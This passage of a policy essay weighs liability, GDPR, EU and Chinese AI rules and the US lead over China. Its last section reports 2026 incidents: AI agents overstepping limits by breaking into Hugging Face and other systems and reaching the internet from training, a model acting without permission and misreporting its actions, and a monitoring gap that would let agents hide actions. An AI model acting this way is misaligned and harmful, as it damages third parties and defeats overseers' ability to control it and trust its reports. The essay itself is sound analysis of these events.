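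*p* × min(*H*, *W*).

Suppose a laboratory worth $50 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss to everyone is $1 billion, but the laboratory's own expected payment is only $50 million, because it can't pay more than it is worth. If a $100 million precaution would remove the risk, society would gain $900 million on average but the laboratory would lose $50 million, so a laboratory that considered only its own money would take the risk.

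Shavell also concluded that companies that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause will take part in risky activities too often and have less reason to buy insurance, since much of it would protect other people. In his analysis, a negligence rule gives such companies a somewhat stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing.

How much of the harm a company can pay for therefore depends on its size. The laboratory in the example could pay for all of an $18 billion harm like the one Meta settled, half of a $100 billion harm, and a twentieth of the trillion-dollar disaster. A start-up worth $200 million could not cover even the $1 billion in property damage at which a risk counts as catastrophic under the state laws. Yet small firms are the ones accelerationists most want to protect from other rules.

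Shavell's earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compared the two approaches more generally. Liability does better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it costs less to run because the courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation does better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a suit. Sacks has a good case on knowledge of the risks, since laboratories know their models better than any federal office does. But when the harm is very large, the other conditions favor regulation.

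A laboratory could realistically escape a suit. If attackers black out a city with help from several models, including an open one modified by strangers, victims may be unable to prove which model made the difference. Courts are also slow. *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris 2025) estimated that rulings on AI liability could take from a few years to more than a decade, during which a laboratory may release many new models. In a CNBC interview quoted in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle 2026), Bessent himself imagined laboratories warning of a 10 percent chance of an "extinction-level event" while asking for relief from liability. No court could handle such an event, because there would be nobody to sue.

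Insurance could fill part of the gap, because an insurer that expected to pay claims would charge careless companies more. But insurers have been moving away from the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. CCIA had warned that state laws might make some AI tools uninsurable, but a major worry in the Financial Times report was that the models were unpredictable.

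Panelists at the October discussion that Keith describes considered compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that makes nuclear operators carry private insurance and share the cost of a large accident. They noted that AI risks are hard to price because the technology changes quickly and because different companies' systems may share the same weakness, which could expose an insurer to claims from all its customers at once. The nuclear law also caps the industry's total liability, so a similar law for AI would not fully solve Shavell's problem.

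There are other ways to strengthen liability. Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe, so that companies pay for the larger risk while they can still afford to. Murphy says the bill he and Hawley wrote would threaten company heads with prison, a penalty that does not depend on a company's assets. All of these would create new liability aimed at AI, which accelerationists who rely on existing law oppose. Their position can be consistent, but it leaves the worst disasters mostly uncovered.

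### California's SB 813 and Europe's product rules

California has tried using liability to encourage AI audits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 along with AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). SB 813 lets the state recognize independent verification organizations, which check AI systems and models. Companies don't need an audit to do business in the state, but having one can help reduce their legal liability for AI harms (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

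This arrangement is milder than the one Sacks attacked because the audit is voluntary and helps a company in court without replacing the court. It also gives firms a reason to be careful without burdening those that decline the audit. A lenient auditor could sell legal protection to firms that have done little to earn it, which is presumably why AB 1405 forbids auditors to check their own work or to have a financial interest that could affect their judgment. Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws and to consider placing verifiers inside frontier companies, so the voluntary scheme may become stricter.

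The European Union has changed its general law instead. Its new product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026 and treat standalone software as a product under strict liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). They cover AI systems and make claims easier to prove. A judge can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. However, only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to use other law.

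Constantin thinks Europe reached Sacks's conclusion about liability before he did. This is partly right, since in February 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability and left the matter largely to product law. But Europe also kept its AI Act, whereas Sacks cites liability as a reason not to have an approval regime. The product rules apply to both American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. They exempt free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so they may not cover some open models. That exemption could help a Chinese laboratory that gives its model away more than an American one that sells access.

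## Europe and China as tests of whether rules cost the lead

Europe's product liability rules are the newest of its many technology laws, which accelerationists treat as a warning. Announcing his Senate hearing of May 2025, Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes the line as typical of the race argument. Europe has strict rules and few leading AI companies, which fits the accelerationist argument, but China also has strict rules, and its laboratories have narrowed the gap with American ones.

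### What Europe's data-protection law cost

The best European evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU passed in April 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over data about them, including the right to see and delete it. Firms need a legal basis, often consent, to use this data, and regulators can fine a firm up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

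Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, measured the effect on venture capital. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that the law covers:

effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before).

Subtracting the change in the United States from the change in Europe removes anything that moved investment equally in both places. According to a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (2021), the records ran from January 2014 to April 2019, and monthly deals in Europe fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States. The fall was about 31 percent for ventures that relied heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals. It was largest in the first six months, and part of it lasted through the next six. The economists blamed compliance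 costs and investors' uncertainty about what regulators in different countries would accept.

Lobbyists and think tanks have more often used an earlier version of this study. In November 2018 the ITIF (2018), a Washington think tank on technology policy, announced that venture capital in EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent" since the law took effect. The figure seems to combine 18 percent fewer deals with 39.6 percent less money in each:

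1 − (0.82 × 0.604) ≈ 0.505.

The Common Sense Institute applied the same 39.6 percent to Colorado's technology sector. But the economists had estimated a fall in investment in European ventures relative to American ones over about half a year. If American investment was growing at the time, European investment could have fallen by much less than half.

In a follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compared industries more and less exposed to data rules in both Europe and the United States. In the exposed European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent in relative terms. A general European slump would have hurt the less exposed industries too, so the law probably drove some American investors away.

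Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, report a more dramatic effect. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2 percent. Their explanation starts from a developer who cannot know how well an app will sell. The developer expects revenue of

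*r* = ρ + ε,

where ρ is what the app would really earn and ε is the error in the guess, and launches the app if *r* exceeds the development cost *C₀*. The law raises the cost to *C₁* and cuts revenue by Δ, so the developer now launches only if *r* − Δ > *C₁*. Because the guesses are poor, some of the abandoned apps would have been hits. The data fit this account, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. The economists estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps.

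Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think that Google caused much of the drop. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards. It then removed old apps that did not, in the store's first big clear-out in ten years. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple removes outdated apps continually, and its store had no comparable drop.

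The clear-out explains the departures better than the drop in launches. The Oxford group attributes that drop to stricter screening of copycat apps, but successful launches fell almost as much as the rest, which is odd if screening was the cause. Janßen and her co-authors also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers suggest that the law did reduce the number of apps, probably by less than a third, though the survey missed developers who had quit the business.

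*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) suggests a milder cost, based on records from a firm that tracks customers of online travel agencies. Once GDPR required websites to ask permission, the firm could observe 12.5 percent fewer consumers. Somers explains in *In a twist, GDPR made some user data more valuable to marketers* that the remaining ones were about 8 percent easier to follow. Many who refused had probably been blocking trackers already, which made them look like a new person on each visit. Advertisers valued the remaining customers more, which made up for some of the lost revenue. The data cover one small company from January to July 2018, and Salz thought the law fell harder on firms like it than on Google or Facebook.

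Johnson (2023) reviews the literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and concludes that most studies found harm to firms, especially small ones, and that the evidence on innovation is more mixed. He warns that a good comparison group is hard to find because the GDPR also binds foreign firms that serve Europeans. If it burdened American ventures too, comparing European ventures with them understates the harm. A separate shock to Europe after May 2018 could instead make the comparison overstate it.

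Together, these studies solidly support the regulation reply on one point, that a broad and demanding law reduced investment in young European technology firms and probably reduced the number of new products.

### How far the European evidence carries

The GDPR covers almost every organization that handles personal data, including charities and governments. In Johnson's figures, most of the fines up to September 2022 were €10,000 or less, so regulators were pursuing small offenders as well as Amazon and Meta. By contrast, the main duties in the American frontier safety laws begin at $500 million in revenue, so hardly any start-up in the venture-capital study would have had to give California a safety plan. The European findings are more relevant to laws like Colorado's original act, which also covered ordinary businesses.

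They also have little to do with a patchwork of laws. The EU wrote one law for all its members partly to replace differing national rules, much as Congress would if it preempted the states with a strict federal standard. Investors still worried that national regulators would each apply it differently. A federal AI law that fifty state attorneys general could enforce might cause the same worry.

Europe was also behind before 2018. Jia and her co-authors measured a change from an existing level, and reversing a 26.1 percent fall would increase the number of deals by a factor of

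1 ÷ (1 − 0.261) ≈ 1.35,

or about a third. That would help, but it would not create a European OpenAI. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes the transatlantic gap mainly to fragmented and shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. Expensive electricity adds to the cost of European data centers. An accelerationist could answer that several of these causes are themselves regulation. That is fair, but laws on bankruptcy and dismissal say little about whether a laboratory should have to publish a safety plan.

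American companies have to obey European rules when they sell in Europe. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) points out that the AI industry already complies with EU rules "substantially more onerous" than those of any American state. OpenAI and Google still lead the field. The comparison is less reassuring for small firms, because an American start-up can grow at home before it faces the European rules, while a European one faces them from the start. Companies can also respond to a rule by staying out of the market.

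### AI products that Europeans get late

In June 2026, Apple announced that its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no date for a European release. In September, ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* confirmed that the assistant had launched without support for EU iPhones and iPads.

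The obstacle was the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology platforms open their systems to rivals. Apple said the act would require it to give other companies' assistants nearly unlimited access to a user's phone, including the power to read messages and make purchases. It proposed introducing an intermediary program over 18 months to limit this access, but the European Commission refused (PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* (2026)). A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the decision to withhold the product "is Apple's and Apple's only", since nothing in the act bans new products (PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*).

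Both accounts can be true. The Digital Markets Act allows Siri AI but forbids Apple to keep its functions from competitors, and Apple chose to wait. Data-protection law does not seem to be the cause, because Apple did not exclude the United Kingdom, which has privacy rules much like the EU's but is outside the act.

This is good evidence that rules can delay AI products. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports a similar finding for privacy law and language models. But the delay fell on Europeans, while Americans received Siri AI on schedule and Apple's engineers kept the abilities they had developed. The cost to the United States is whatever sales Apple loses in Europe, which provides nearly 27 percent of the company's sales. That loss matters if leadership means worldwide use of American products, but very little if it means having the best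 model.

Europe's general law on AI, the AI Act, has had less time to cause delays. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or lending. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. An amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force six days before the first deadline and postponed the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

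European legislators presumably wouldn't have postponed duties they thought were cheap to meet, so the Omnibus supports the reply much as Colorado's retreat does. The postponement also means that the high-risk rules have never applied. They may have discouraged some investors in advance, but they can't explain why Europe fell behind while the leading laboratories grew up elsewhere. The act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models apply to American and European laboratories alike when they sell in Europe.

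### China's rules on AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has issued a series of binding rules that apply throughout the country.

| Rule | In force from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Companies register certain algorithms with the regulator |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Companies file their algorithms and complete a security assessment before offering a service to the public |
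| Labeling measures | September 2025 | AI-generated content carries visible labels and hidden markers |
| Rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Special duties for services that behave like people |

The 2023 measures matter most for the race. A company has to show, among other things, that its service respects "core socialist values". Regulators had planned to license every service and require that all output be accurate, but dropped both from the final text, as Abiri describes. The measures apply only to services for the public, so a laboratory can train, test and use a model internally while it waits for clearance.

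Sacks predicted that a testing body like Amodei's would let China win, but China already makes its own companies pass a government check before they launch a chatbot. The Chinese check mainly covers political content, whereas Amodei wanted tests for dangerous abilities, but a delay of the same length would set a company back equally in either case.

The search company Baidu had a long wait. It presented its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until the end of August. Abiri, citing the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, attributes the gap of roughly six months to the mandatory security assessment. However, the measures took effect only on 15 August, so for most of that time Baidu was waiting for regulators to settle the procedure. By 4 September, eleven companies reportedly had approval, and by March 2025, 346 services had registered. Abiri says that most leading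 Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. A few weeks per model is a modest handicap, and Baidu's experience suggests that waiting for rules can delay a company more than complying with them.

### How a more regulated rival caught up

*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a 2025 letter by Gonzalez, Hester, other state legislators and Gary Marcus, argues that China has "far more national regulation around AI than the US does" and has caught up anyway. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a leaderboard of user votes fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. China's 2023 measures were in force throughout.

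The letter shows that the rules did not stop China, but it cannot rule out that they slowed its progress. Epoch AI estimates that the gap was longest in May 2024, nine months after the measures took effect. The rules may be part of the reason, or the timing may be a coincidence. Chinese laboratories then narrowed the gap under the same rules.

Accelerationists have several explanations for this record. One is that Beijing's spending on chip factories and data centers, which totals of private investment leave out, hides the burden of regulation. But if money can offset that burden, American laboratories have far more private investment to do it with.

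A second explanation is selective enforcement. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, argues that China is deliberately lenient to give its firms a short-term advantage. A regulator that answers to the Communist Party can also speed up approval for a favored company, while an American agency has to treat applicants alike or face a lawsuit. This is a serious objection to copying the Chinese system, but the rules still affect large companies. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reported that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing products before the July rules took effect.

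Chinese companies also have the advantage of a single national set of rules, whereas American firms may face many. This explanation supports federal preemption more than the others do, but it weakens the rest of the reply. If China can compete because its strict rules are uniform, then strict rules are tolerable and Congress could impose them on American laboratories.

China's rules may even help Chinese firms by keeping competitors out. Apple's Siri AI is unavailable in China, where Apple says it is still working through regulatory requirements. Europe's rules also delay the product, but Europe has few companies ready to take Apple's place.

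The last explanation is copying. Chinese developers can train on the answers of American models, read published research and hire people who have worked in American laboratories, so they need less time than the firms that went first. This is plausible, and it would make Chinese rules appear to slow developers less than they do. But copying also weakens the fear that delaying American releases would shrink the lead. If Chinese laboratories only copied, and took τ months to match each American release, a rule that delayed American releases by *d* months would delay the copies by *d* months too, and the gap would stay at τ. If they worked independently, the same rule would cut the lead by *d* months. China does some of both, so the loss should lie somewhere between zero and *d*, and an accelerationist who attributes more of China's progress to copying should expect a smaller loss.

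### Abiri's case against racing without rules

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, opposes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He argues that this belief depends on three false assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules cause delays large enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than careless deployment removes.

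Against the first, Abiri shows how quickly AI abilities spread. The cost of running a model at a given level fell 280-fold in about two years, developers released two-thirds of the foundation models of 2023 openly, and researchers change jobs often. This is good evidence that no particular ability stays exclusive for long, but a leader that keeps improving can stay ahead even if rivals soon match each of its past abilities. Epoch AI's estimates fit this pattern. Abiri's stronger point is that anyone who gives up safety for a lead of about seven months should explain what that lead would be worth.

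He has much less evidence about AI for the claim that good rules do not slow innovation. He cites a British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision. The scheme cut the time they needed for authorization by 40 percent. Firms in the scheme also raised more money, but regulators chose who took part. He also cites California's electric-car mandate, but that mandate created buyers for companies like Tesla, and a rule about safety plans creates no demand for AI. He describes a survey as early data on AI regulation because 57 percent of institutional investors in it wanted regulatory clarity, but they were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency.

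Abiri's example from drug regulation helps the other side. American regulators cut the median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That shows regulators can work faster, but a 9.9-month review of each AI model would still last longer than the average American lead. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, and notes that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. His conclusion that the design of regulation matters more than the amount is sensible, but it leaves open whether legislators will design rules well.

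In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, traces a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which people admire a technology, then fear it, and then legislate. He argues that legislators know too little to write rules for something that changes quickly, that large companies end up shaping those rules to suit themselves, and that agencies struggle to revise outdated rules. He would rely instead on the general law of contracts, fraud and injury.

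The GDPR's effect on small firms supports his point about large companies. His worry about outdated rules fits AI less well so far, since Colorado replaced its act before it took effect, the EU postponed its high-risk duties, and China dropped blanket licensing within months of proposing it. Some of this indecision still burdened companies, which prepared for duties that never came or, in Baidu's case, had to wait.

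Abiri's title refers to a spiral in which each country drops its rules because it fears the other. Events gave that description some support: Beijing softened its draft in 2023, and Congress came close to suspending every state's AI laws in 2025. But China has since added the labeling measures and the rules on human-like services, which it would have been unlikely to do if it believed every rule would lose it the race. Abiri himself notes that Beijing's concessions were narrow, because the party wants to control what people read as well as win.

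Abiri disputes the third assumption by arguing that if abilities spread within months, a country that races ahead without safeguards soon hands dangerous ones to its rivals and to criminals. This argument is convincing for stolen or openly released models. Such rapid spread would also limit what American rules can do, because a dangerous ability that American laboratories held back might appear in a Chinese model a few months later. That gives Washington and Beijing a reason to agree on rules, though Abiri thinks the race prevents them from doing so. A rule that only the United States adopts can still reduce the chance of an accident at an American laboratory.

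## The laboratory incidents of 2026 and the time they cost

In its 2025 warning, CNAS had to argue from nuclear power because it had no comparable AI accident to cite. In the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers, and both companies stopped some of their work to keep it from happening again. The direct harm was small, but the stoppages lasted days and weeks, so they can be compared with the US lead over China, which is also measured in time.

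### What the agents did

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of the agents left the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security staff noticed the activity and stopped it. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face's staff were already containing it, with help from open-source models, when the two companies' teams made contact.

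Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced this on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported that month that three organizations were affected.

OpenAI had another failure on 20 September. A research model in training, meant to work offline, reached the public internet and used a chatbot there. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Some wire reports, such as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, give the date as 2 September, which is almost certainly a mistake, since OpenAI says it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause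 began.

On 25 September OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agencies found no sign that non-public data had leaked, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Altman said that day that the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe event the company had seen. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that, by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

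### How long the work stopped

On 18 August, OpenAI explained the first stoppage in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the July break-in, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a restricted version "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Developers rely heavily on this training method, which rewards a model for good results on tasks, to produce capable agents. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

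The largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI published that post. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

After the September failure, OpenAI stopped only the affected run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It decided never to resume training the model involved, so it also lost the computing time already spent on it.

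| Company | Work that stopped | When | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Summer; announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Largest planned training run | Until 28 August | At least 10 days |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | No new date |
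| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Summer; disclosed 31 August | Several weeks |

The Anthropic row comes from the company's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

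The time lost to the shelved model is the hardest to estimate. OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra to handle long tasks with little supervision and planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that in tests the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Until OpenAI releases something better, the country loses the model's improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale. Nobody outside the company can say how large that improvement is.

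OpenAI has also paused work over misbehavior that never reached another organization. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, it described withdrawing its staff's access to a model trained for long tasks, building new tests, and then restoring limited access. Such pauses may be more common than the public record shows.

### The pauses as a share of the lead

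OpenAI's two general pauses add up to

14 + 11 = 25 days.

Sacks's most recent estimate put the American lead at six to nine months, or roughly 183 to 274 days. If every day of the pauses came off the lead, they cost between

25 ÷ 274 ≈ 9 percent and 25 ÷ 183 ≈ 14 percent

of it. With Epoch AI's average gap of seven months the figure is about 12 percent. For incidents that hurt nobody, this is a surprisingly large share.

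The total depends on what counts as a lost day. OpenAI dates the September pause from the day it stopped the affected run, but the Associated Press reports that the company decided on the wider halt on 25 September, so most other work may have stopped for only six days. The total could also be higher, because the hold on the largest run may have mattered more than the two-week pause it overlapped with. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, the company traced it to its own agents on 20 July. If the hold began then, it lasted 39 days.

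| Assumption | Days lost | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own count of both pauses | 25 | 14% | 9% |
| September pause counted from 25 September | 20 | 11% | 7% |
| Largest run held from 20 July, plus 11 days in September | 50 | 27% | 18% |
| Both pauses, with half of OpenAI's progress continuing | 12.5 | 7% | 5% |

The last row is probably the most accurate for the company, since OpenAI kept doing smaller training runs and evaluations during the August hold. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the largest run restarted. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model came from the company's largest training run so far. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release but has not said by how much.

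The September halt may have slowed research more per day, because it also covered tool use. According to OpenAI, by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 worth of them a day. Losing the best agents slows researchers' other projects too, although they could presumably fall back on older models.

### Why the country lost less than the company

A stoppage at OpenAI, like a federal suspension of one company's model, costs the country less than it costs the company. If several laboratories are about equally far ahead, the national delay is roughly the shortest delay among them:

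national delay ≈ min(*d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃),

where each *d* is the time one laboratory lost. If OpenAI lost 25 days and a rival of equal strength lost none, the best American model would arrive on time. Anthropic did lose some time of its own, but in August Axios reported that neither company was stopping. The 9 to 14 percent is therefore closer to a ceiling than to an estimate. It also ignores copying, which would delay Chinese laboratories along with the American ones.

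The break-in was only one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for slowing down in August. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A laboratory with an equally capable model and no accident might have paused too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) treated the slowdown as a response to the model's cyber abilities, possibly the first public case of its kind.

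### The permanent cost of monitoring

The pauses ended, but the monitoring OpenAI introduced will continue. Automated systems now check what its models do during training and testing, and OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity they check. If a company has a fixed number of chips and its training consists entirely of monitored work, a job planned for *T* days takes 1.2*T*. The extra time equals both pauses together when

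0.2 × *T* = 25, so *T* = 125 days.

On those assumptions, after about four months of planned training the monitoring has caused as much delay as both pauses together, and the delay keeps growing. The real delay should be smaller, because much of the work of training a model lies outside the monitored part, the overhead varies between jobs, and OpenAI can buy more chips. Still, this supports the regulation reply better than anything in the state laws does, because it is a developer's own estimate of the burden of a serious safety measure. If Congress required every American laboratory to monitor its models this closely, they would all bear that burden at once.

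However, OpenAI adopted the measure though no law required it, presumably because it thought the alternative was worse. A mandate would add no burden for a laboratory that would do the same work anyway. It would add one if the rule were badly designed or outlasted its purpose, and a company can revise its own monitoring much faster than Congress can revise a law.

The money mattered less than the time. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the July break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the engineers' time. The highest estimate of the cost of a year's paperwork under New York's law as first drafted was $2.8 million. The computing for this one investigation therefore probably cost 1.4 to 5.4 times as much, though a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford either.

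### The political cost

The July break-in revived the idea of a shutdown requirement, which state legislators had dropped after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Within weeks, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told CNBC that Congress should pass it this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without permission, according to an article on his office's website. Such a rule would be easy enough for OpenAI to follow, since it suspended its own models twice in three months. It could be much harder for developers of open models, which nobody can recall once they have been downloaded.

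Josh Hawley had already opened a Senate probe of OpenAI over the break-in when the Federal Trade Commission confirmed at the end of September that it was examining the leading laboratories. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before the break-in became public. Officials abroad also have reason to take an interest, since The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that another OpenAI model accessed a database of Australia's health system.

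The midterm elections made further pressure likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups have said their oversight in the new Congress will cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, led by two Democrats and a Republican, plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and a federal power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. OpenAI itself has argued that companies should be required to publicly track how close their systems are to improving themselves.

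On a small scale, this is the sequence CNAS predicted: an accident, then alarm, then proposals for stricter rules than before. The match is imperfect, because many of the proposals predate the incidents, and the voters who told pollsters in November that AI and data centers mattered to them may have been thinking about electricity bills. The sequence has also stopped well short of its final step. Trump told reporters in late September that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", and at the start of December the form of any new federal law was still unclear. So far the politics has caused the companies legal work and uncertainty, but nobody has estimated how many months of delay, if any, have resulted.

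### The case that the system worked

An accelerationist can take comfort from nearly every fact in this record. Nobody died, and the companies acted without orders from a regulator. Hugging Face's own staff stopped the worst attack, partly by using AI. OpenAI paused, repaired its systems and released a major new model within two months of the break-in. It then called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, when a company has strong reason to want something to show.

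The pauses also produced useful results. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its research systems. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, compression software that many web programs use, and its maintainers released corrected versions after OpenAI reported the flaw.

On the accelerationist view, the main danger is overreaction. Sacks told CBS News in September, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Accelerationists argue that a contained break-in does no lasting damage, but that a licensing system passed by Congress in response would.

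The claim that the companies had corrected the fault is the weak point. OpenAI's own tests suggested that they had. In simulations modeled on the July incident, with production safeguards off, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But Mint reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a different simulation. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The September failure came about a month after OpenAI announced stronger network controls.

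OpenAI's response in September was also slow by its own August standard. Under that standard, staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. The September run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI may have given that alert a lower priority, in which case its system ranked the alert too low for a model that had reached the internet.

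Outsiders cannot easily check the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes.

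Customers played little visible part, though Sacks credits them with disciplining careless suppliers. Hugging Face was a victim of the July attack it discovered, and OpenAI's safety staff decided against GPT-6.1 Astra. The companies did correct themselves to some extent, but under pressure from lawmakers, outside experts and the press, and it is hard to know how much they would have done without that pressure.

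### The case that accidents already cost more

Supporters of the disaster warning can point out that the 2026 incidents, though minor, stopped important work at OpenAI for about 25 days, while no state safety law has caused a documented delay of even one day at any laboratory. According to the Free Press Journal, the Wall Street Journal called the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could slow the industry.

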